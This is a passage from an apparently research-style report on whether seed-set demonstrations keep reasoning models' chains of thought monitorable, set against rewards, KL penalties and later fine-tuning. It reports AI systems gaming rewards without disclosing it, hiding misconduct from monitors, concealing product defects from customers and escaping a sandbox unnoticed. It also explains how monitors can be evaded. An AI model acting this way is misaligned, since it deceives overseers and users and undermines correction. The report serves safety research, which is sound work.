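Tasks whose reasoning was sufficient before reinforcement learning also usually had sufficient reasoning afterwards (rank correlation 0.62), and causal importance showed a weaker version of the same pattern (0.40). This might mean the starting point has a lasting effect, but some tasks may require more written work at every stage. The comparison with and without the examples is better evidence because it changes the starting point on the same tasks.

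Neither measure can establish that a chain is fully faithful. A model might follow a teacher's hint by inventing two returned pens and using them to calculate 71. The text would affect the answer, and an outside reader could reach 71 from it, but the text would not mention the hint.

### Mismatches that grew after a cold start

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* that reasoning and answers became less consistent with each other in a model that finds objects in photographs. The model receives a request that doesn't name the object, such as one for something to hold soapy water while rinsing dishes. It reasons about what the person needs, then gives the position of a box around the object, such as a bucket, and a label.

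The researchers reproduced an existing recipe, UniVG-R1, on a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, produced the seed set by writing a chain of thought for each image. It was given the correct object and its position beforehand, and the researchers kept only chains that ended in a correct answer. The demonstrations were therefore explanations of a known answer, which makes them a good example of how readable seed data might be weakly linked to the original computation.

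The model then went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Its reward depended only on its output format and how well its box overlapped the correct one. A model that reasoned about a knife but drew its box around the correct pair of scissors would lose no reward.

Sun and colleagues counted a mismatch when the box was correct but the label named the wrong object. They tested the model on 10,000 examples, half typical requests and half unusual ones, such as finding a chair to stand on while changing a light bulb.

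| Measure | After the cold start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 61.36% | 62.73% |
| Mismatches, all examples | 4.01% | 4.98% |
| Mismatches, typical requests | 3.54% | 5.04% |
| Mismatches, unusual requests | 4.48% | 4.92% |
| Mismatches as a share of correct boxes | 6.54% | 7.94% |

The increase is small but unlikely to be chance. Reinforcement learning introduced a mismatch in 229 examples and removed a mismatch in 132. The increase occurred despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, 40 times the coefficient in the Countdown experiment. Most of the increase came from typical requests, so confusion about unusual ones would not fully explain it.

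Sun and colleagues put more weight on the 539 boxes that were wrong before reinforcement learning and correct afterwards. Of these, 85 (15.8%) had the wrong label, 2.4 times the original rate among correct boxes. They conclude that a disproportionate share of the model's accuracy gains came without correct reasoning. But the model had failed these examples before, so they were probably harder than average, and it may have named many of the objects wrongly then too. The change from 4.01% to 4.98% is a fairer measure because it covers the same examples before and after.

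The count is also only a proxy for faithfulness, because it is based on the label in the final answer and not on the reasoning text. The label comes after the box and doesn't affect the reward, so the labels could have become less reliable while the reasoning stayed the same.

The study shows that demonstrations with correct answers do not prevent mismatches from increasing. It can't show whether they slowed the increase, because the researchers did not repeat the UniVG-R1 recipe without its cold start. The closest comparison is their own method, which uses no reasoning demonstrations and adds two rewards for reasoning that supports the correct answer. These rewards raised the share of correct labels from 83.7% to 86.6% on typical requests and from 71.5% to 75.0% on unusual ones. The reported scores imply that the method still paired a correct box with a wrong label in 4.2% of typical examples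 and 5.9% of unusual ones. The average is about 5%, almost the same as for the model with the cold start. The two methods used different training examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed set, but it gives no sign that the demonstrations helped or hurt much.

### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning more revealing

Reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracks two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, through 800 steps of training that rewarded only accuracy and format. Both had already learned from demonstrations to write long chains of thought.

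In most of the tests, the researchers added a hint to a question, then had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the hint had changed the answer. They scored the result as:

g-mean² = share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case scores 0.64. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0, because it is wrong about every case it should not flag.

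The type of training data made a large difference. The table gives the average change in this score for the two models on science, code and general questions. The early figure is the largest improvement in the first 300 steps, and the later figure is any change from that peak.

| Training data | Early change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
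| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The researchers picked the best early result and measured later progress from it. This exaggerates the contrast between early and later training, because a lucky early score would inflate the early gain and shrink the later one. Still, most of the improvement seems to come early. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it harder to monitor on code questions and in tests of deliberate underperformance.

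Adding a final training stage on instruction-following data also helped. The best overall score rose from 0.542 without such data to 0.639 with the extra stage for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model. The extra stage doubled the training from 600 steps to 1,200, but the data probably explains much of the gain, since mixing in the same kind of data from the start also gave good results within 800 steps.

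Training on difficult problems helped much less. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, but 0.21 after training on problems it solved in no more than half of its attempts. On mathematics questions, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The researchers suggest that the model succeeded too rarely on the hard problems to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly.

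These results could mean that the seed set matters indirectly. Models whose output had become less varied were usually easier to monitor, which suggests that reinforcement learning helped by concentrating on fewer patterns of reasoning. The seed set supplies many of the patterns it selects from. If the demonstrations include patterns that mention outside influences, reinforcement learning might settle on those. The experiment did not vary the demonstrations, so it can't test this.

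The improvement may also be partly an artefact of the test. Monitorability rose when the model paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. It tended to fall when the model paid more attention to its reasoning while answering. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that repeated more of the prompt would be more likely to mention them, even if its reasoning did little to produce the answer. The researchers warn that this could make a model seem more monitorable than it is.

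To check whether gains on the hint tests reflected a real link between reasoning and answer, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B that scored well on the hint tests usually did well on this test too, so its gains probably reflect a real link. The agreement was less consistent for the smaller model.

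*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the question at OpenAI with larger models and a broader set of tests. It found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the most advanced models tested. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor did better when it could also read the model's reasoning about follow-up questions.

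The two studies changed reasoning length at different stages, which may explain why their findings on length seem to conflict. Guan and colleagues let finished models reason for longer, which gives a monitor more text to examine. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* raised the length limit during training, which may have led the model to ramble. A developer could therefore train a model with a tight limit and raise the limit in use, though neither study tested this combination.

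*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes earlier, less encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely on hints more often without disclosing it proportionally more often. This could happen even if the reasoning became no less honest in any single case, because there would be more influences to disclose. All of this is indirect evidence about seed sets, because the studies follow the effects of later training from a given starting point. It does show that the choice of problems for reinforcement learning can substantially change monitorability after the developer has finished with the seed set.

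### Demonstrations written by models

Monitoring the chain of thought works less well if a model can change what its reasoning looks like on request, an ability called chain-of-thought controllability. Researchers test it by asking a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model with high controllability could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

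This ability was still weak in early 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, but 61.9% of the time in its final answers. According to OpenAI, which took part in the work, the tested models' scores for reasoning ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models had more control, while longer reinforcement learning and harder problems reduced it. OpenAI said it would track the measure in its new models from GPT-5.4 onwards.

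By November the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can each increase controllability. The finding about reinforcement learning conflicts with the earlier trend. The effect may depend on the problems, the rewards and the amount of training, so the two results may hold for different models. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

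The finding about model-written data matters for seed sets because models write most of them, as they did for Qwen3 and R1. One possible explanation for the finding is that developers tell the writing model what kind of reasoning to produce, then discard examples that don't comply. A model trained on the remaining examples might learn to adjust its reasoning to a reader's wishes, as well as learning the intended style.

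This explanation is speculative, and it probably doesn't apply equally to all model-written data. Reasoning that a developer keeps unchanged is at least what the model wrote before its answer, while reasoning rewritten by a second model also reflects the rewriter's instructions. OpenAI's finding is a reason to measure controllability before and after fine-tuning on a seed set, even a readable one. It doesn't show that any particular seed set would raise controllability, or that a rise would last through reinforcement learning.

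Instruction-following data may involve a trade-off. It produced some of the largest improvements in monitorability in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, but it could also make a model better at following instructions about its own reasoning. The study did not measure this controllability, so a developer who used the data to improve monitorability would need to check both.

Low controllability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A model that can't alter its reasoning on request might still omit an influence because it never learned to mention one. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the unprepared model usually omitted the cue, even though it wasn't told to hide it.

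### Reasoning that the model never writes

A seed set can influence only the reasoning that a model writes down. Korbak and colleagues argue that models must write out their reasoning to solve sufficiently hard problems, but this applies to fewer problems as models become able to do more without writing. When a model can solve a problem without writing, its written reasoning might still be faithful, but only as a habit learned in training.

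OpenAI's lifecycle study finds that better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to perform tasks without a chain of thought. The study measures pretraining quality by perplexity, which is lower when a base model predicts text better. OpenAI treats this ability and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

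draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. In such a model, the computation for each token passes through some of the same layers several times. The model can then carry out a longer series of dependent steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the limit on unwritten reasoning that Korbak and colleagues described.

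The AI Security Institute predicted in a May 2026 paper that oversight would become harder, and followed up with a December report by Taylor and colleagues. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

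The pen problem takes a student well under a minute. A model with Astra's ability could probably solve it without writing anything, so a clear explanation in its chain of thought would be weak evidence of how it found the answer. The same may now be true of many school mathematics problems that researchers use to study readable reasoning. A seed set made of such problems could teach a model to write explanations it doesn't need to find the answer. Harder problems would be more likely to make the model use the text to work out the answer.

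Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and did not report how often models do this in ordinary use.

Another of its experiments shows why overseers can't easily rely on watching actions alone. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the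 most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to company documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026). This fits with Astra's greater ability to work without writing, but doesn't prove that one caused the other, because its training may have differed in many other ways, including its demonstrations.

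These results for the newest models reduce how much a developer can expect from a seed set, though none comes from an experiment that varied one. Verbalization fine-tuning worked on a model that could follow a cue with or without saying so, which suggests that demonstrations can create a habit of disclosure even where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. It is uncertain whether that habit would last through much longer training, because an outcome reward gives the model no direct reason to keep it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes to add such a reason through a separate training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output.

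## How does the seed set compare with other ways to keep reasoning readable?

A developer can shape a model's reasoning text before, during or after reinforcement learning. A seed set does so before and takes few resources, but nothing in the later reward preserves what the model learned from it. The alternatives take more resources, and several of them put training pressure on the reasoning, which can make it less honest.

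| When | What the developer does | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Fine-tunes on demonstrations | Writing and editing the examples | Later training undoes the effect |
| During | Rewards or penalises the reasoning text | A grade for every rollout, and sometimes a little accuracy | The model learns to hide misconduct |
| During | Adds a KL penalty | Slower learning of every kind | The wording stays the same while the behaviour changes |
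| After | Fine-tunes on more reasoning examples | Another dataset | The model learns to adjust its reasoning on request |
| After | Trains the reasoning to reveal more about the answer | Another round of sampling, and longer reasoning | Words take on private meanings, or the behaviour shifts too |

The studies of these alternatives did not also vary the seed set, so they bear on the comparison only indirectly.

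### Grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning

The most direct method is to make the reward depend on the reasoning text. A language consistency reward is a mild case because it depends only on which language the model uses. A grader that judges the content of the reasoning is riskier. Bakker and Anwar recount a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that training against a monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to see.

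Newer figures come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its account of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward process had access to the reasoning. Google was looking for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common.

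If hacking rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while disclosed hacks, which a monitor could notice by reading the model's reasoning, would have fallen from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the grading is the likely cause. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-scale model, though. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Grading the reasoning might contribute to this control, but model families differ in many other ways.

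### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of the language models it used as graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. It found this by building a system to detect such access and scanning past training runs. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, so even well-informed outsiders could not tell that it had occurred.

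OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

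Redwood Research reviewed an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer also estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to stop mentioning things such as power-seeking goals.

OpenAI's checks could miss an effect of that kind because it would be rare. Suppose the model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is about 15 rollouts per million, far too few to change the average score. The monitorability score might not change either, since the model would still reason openly about everything else. A monitor could probably still catch harmful actions, but the developer would lose evidence about the model's goals.

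The comparison of graders could also miss a small effect. Two graders that aren't shown the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, which would hide a 1% effect of access to the reasoning. The reviewer guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected rollouts and the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of those, the run would still have included 1.5 billion tokens of training against the reasoning.

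OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied such pressure. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties. But a model might stop mentioning a rare bad motive before its general tone changed, and Redwood asked for experiments to test this.

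### Rewards that never see the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect its readability. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, addresses this problem. The reasoning could still become less readable in two simple ways.

A model uses the same parameters to produce its reasoning and its answers, so if it learns to avoid certain admissions in its answers, it may start to avoid them in its reasoning too. Redwood Research calls this spillover and thinks it could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading of reasoning.

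The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning, and reinforcement learning updates both. Suppose a model writes 100 rollouts for the pen problem and copies the number 69 from an answer key in every one. In 50 of them, it admits the copying in its reasoning. A grader reads only the answers and gives a reward of 0 to any that mention the key and 1 to the rest. An answer is more likely to mention the key if the reasoning already has, so suppose that the answer mentions it in 30 of those 50 rollouts and in only 5 of the other 50.

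The candid rollouts then earn 0.4 on average and the others earn 0.9. Under GRPO, their average advantages are about −0.52 and +0.52. Training therefore makes candid reasoning rarer, even though the grader never read it.

Bakker and Anwar cite a 2026 finding that obfuscation learned from output supervision can also carry over to tasks not used in training. A seed set doesn't prevent this, because preference training often comes later, as it did for Qwen3. That training may change the reasoning even if the developer grades only the output.

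A KL penalty may make reasoning less faithful, even as it keeps the text close to a readable starting point. In preliminary results from Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the AI Security Institute, models learned during reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in a coding environment, although they had been told about the flaws and asked not to exploit them. The model trained with a KL penalty had unfaithful reasoning when it exploited the flaws, whereas the one trained without it had faithful reasoning.

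This difference between two runs could be chance, but it has a plausible explanation. The original model would rarely write that it was about to break a rule, so the penalty discourages such admissions. Hacking without comment may require a smaller change to the text. If so, the penalty's effect on admissions could depend on the seed set, which shapes the reference model. A penalty might preserve admissions if the demonstrations had made them common, and suppress them if there had been none.

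### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

A developer can also fine-tune on readable reasoning examples after reinforcement learning, when the long training run can no longer undo their effect. R1's second fine-tuning came between two rounds of reinforcement learning, so the second round could still weaken its effect.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such fine-tuning could make models follow instructions about their own reasoning. The benchmark pairs each of 300 questions with one of six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase, use the JSON data format, write in capitals or avoid commas. On average, six open models followed these instructions in 15.6% of their chains of thought and 57.3% of their final answers. The 15.6% includes some accidental successes, because the researchers set each word limit so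 that a fifth of ordinary chains would already meet it.

How often the models followed an instruction depended heavily on its type. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, while none of the six models ever followed the instructions to use JSON or capitals. R1 had been rewarded in training for using one language consistently, which may have helped, but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

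The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Its score rose from 11% to 27%. Fine-tuning can therefore change how an already trained reasoning model writes, but here the model still didn't follow most instructions.

It is less clear whether a higher score is desirable. Kwon and colleagues argue that reasoning that follows instructions is easier to audit, because a program can check steps written in a fixed format. OpenAI describes models' inability to control their reasoning in this way as reassuring for monitoring. Training a model to omit commas from its reasoning may also teach it to omit a motive. OpenAI's later findings raise the same risk for model-written seed sets.

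Late fine-tuning can damage the text in other ways, as it may have done with o3's repeated words. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and later ones described a monitor that would shut it down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model learned to obscure its reasoning, although none of the documents showed obscured reasoning. A filter that checks only how the examples are written would not catch this.

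### Training the reasoning to reveal the answer

Bakker and Anwar propose a separate stage after the usual training. It rewards the mutual information between the chain and the answer given the question, which is how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

The model writes a group of chains and answers for each question. For a chain z followed by answer o, the reward is:

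r = (1/length of o) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′) over all chains z′ in the group)]

Here x is the question and π gives the probability of the answer. The reward is high if the answer is likely after its own chain but unlikely after the other chains.

Suppose the prompt for the pen problem says that a teacher believes the answer is 71. Two of the model's four rollouts follow the teacher, and two work out 69. If all four chains say only "Let me think about this carefully", 71 might have a probability of 0.5 after each of them, so the reward is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. If two chains say "I'll trust the teacher" and two show the arithmetic, 71 might have a probability of 0.9 after the first two and 0.1 after the others. The average is still 0.5, so a chain that leads to 71 earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59.

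No monitor reads the chains, so the model gets no signal about how to fool a particular one. But it could still invent a code, such as writing "blue" before every 71 and "green" before every 69, and earn the same reward. The method therefore limits how far the answers that follow a given chain may move from those the original model would give. The original model would not treat "blue" as a reason to answer 71, so this limit discourages the code but does not rule it out.

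The method also caps the reward for chains that are already among the most informative in their group, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

Bakker and Anwar tested this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating while evading a monitor:

| Measure | Evasive model | After training without the limit | After training with the limit |
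|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that hack the tests | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model hacking less often, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. The researchers call this change replacement. They contrast it with revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing. Replacement is good when the model stops cheating and works honestly, but the objective does not specifically reward honest work and might favour a different behaviour in another model.

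The model that concealed product defects improved more. Before the new training, it denied a defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After 700 steps, it denied defects in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The training only partly reversed the behavior, since the model had denied defects in just 0.7% of conversations before the synthetic documents.

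A third test applied the new stage to reasoning that had become too short. Two hundred steps of training with a length penalty had lowered GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines legibility and coverage. The new stage recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

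Models with undamaged reasoning improved as well. In one comparison, a monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe responses, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. There is weaker evidence that the reasoning mattered more to the answer. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the chance of its final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error. The chains also became about 60% longer.

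After the researchers adjusted for length, the stage did not noticeably increase the model's control over its reasoning on GPQA. That is an advantage over training a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. The method could also repair a model whose seed set had failed, though the researchers leave open whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to teach disclosure

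Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, used a more specific lesson. They wanted models to state how something added to the prompt had affected their answer. The additions included relevant facts, suggested answers, pressure to fail a test and incentives to deceive. The researchers trained separate copies of three models in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used examples written by a copy of the same model, which had private guidance to explain the addition's role. The trained model saw the examples without the guidance.
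- Reinforcement learning used a judge that read the reasoning and answer separately. A rollout earned 4 points if the answer showed the targeted behaviour and the reasoning attributed it to the addition. It lost 2 if only one of these was true, and earned 0 if neither was.
- On-policy self-distillation had the model write its own reasoning while a frozen copy, with the private guidance, indicated which tokens it would have preferred. The model then learned to match those preferences.

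The fine-tuning examples resemble a seed set, and verbalization fine-tuning taught models something similar before reinforcement learning. Here, though, the models could already reason before this fine-tuning, and no further reinforcement learning followed to test whether they would retain what they learned.

When measuring the results, Fu and colleagues had to account for answers that would have been the same without the teacher's remark. Suppose 80 of 100 answers to the pen problem are 71 when the prompt includes the remark, and 20 of 100 are 71 without it. At least 60 of the 80 are due to the remark, but there is no way to tell which. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 48 of the 80. At best, the remark caused all 48, and the detection rate is 48 of 60, or 80%. At worst, 20 of the 48 would have been 71 anyway, and the rate is 28 of 60, or 47%.

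In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the targeted answer with and without the addition, and let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If the monitor flags a share T of the targeted answers, the true detection rate lies between:

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) and min(1, T/R)

Earlier work, including *Monitoring Monitorability*, used only the upper figure. Fu and colleagues report both, multiplied by the share of untargeted answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The scores based on the lower figure, out of 100 and with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, were:

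| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.6 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

Across the three monitors, the upper score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower score rose in 26. But the results don't show which method is best. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3.5-4B the table's highest value for the lower score, but the smallest gain when Llama 3.3 was the monitor. Fine-tuning also had more tuning and four passes through its data, compared with one pass for the other methods.

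The two scores can move in opposite directions. After self-distillation, Qwen3.5-4B's upper score on logic problems with a suggested answer rose by 12.45 points, while its lower score fell by 6.22. The pen problem shows how this could happen. If the model starts to answer 71 in 40 of 100 cases without the remark and nothing else changes, R falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The upper score then rises from 80% to 100%, and the lower score falls from 47% to 20%. A developer who looked only at the upper score would see a large improvement, although the monitor flags exactly the same answers.

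More troubling, the reinforcement learning reward gives 4 points on the deception tasks to a model that lies and explains why, but 0 to an honest model. A model trained on this reward may therefore learn to lie more often as well as more openly. The fine-tuning examples avoid this incentive because they include cases in which the model rejects the pressure. The researchers did not test models instructed to evade the monitor.

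### Is a seed set safer than a reward?

The main argument for a seed set is that it shapes the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, a model discovers which behaviour earns the reward, and some of that behaviour may be cheating. If the reward also depends on how the reasoning looks, the highest-scoring rollouts are those that cheat and look innocent. If a developer uses a seed set instead, the reward does not directly favour hiding a hack that the model discovers later. The growth of silent hacks in Google's small run is an example of what this might avoid.

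The reply is that choosing examples is also a way of optimising the reasoning text. If a developer samples chains from a model and keeps only those that pass a filter, fine-tuning that copied the survivors perfectly would give:

new probability of a chain ∝ old probability × (1 if it passes, 0 if it fails)

Reinforcement learning approaches this same filtered model when the filter is used as the reward and the KL penalty is weak. A filter that removes admissions of cheating therefore discourages them, as a reward that penalises them would.

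Filtering one small seed set differs from using a reward partly because the filter is applied only once. In the earlier example of 200 copied answers, the filter raised the odds of concealment from 3:1 to 15:1. If the developer trained on the surviving answers, sampled again and reapplied the filter, the odds would rise to 75:1, and after five rounds of filtering they would exceed 9,000:1. A pipeline that repeatedly replaces its demonstrations with filtered samples from its latest model is therefore much closer to using a reward.

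The argument from timing also depends on where the demonstrations come from, because it assumes that they predate any cheating. That may be true of examples written by people, but DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions after that model's reinforcement learning. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that had already become hard to monitor.

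A commenter on that review adds that fine-tuning on clean reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if it would otherwise have reasoned openly about bad aims. But the commenter guesses that this matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, because without the clean examples the model might carry over the style of its ordinary answers, which is not much better for faithfulness.

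Turpin and colleagues' experiment supports parts of both positions. Verbalization fine-tuning and debiasing both came before reinforcement learning, but only verbalization fine-tuning made the model more candid, so acting early was not enough to make the demonstrations safe. A fair comparison between a seed set and a reward would need to use the same judgement of the text as a filter before training in one run and as a reward during training in another, then count the silent hacks in each.
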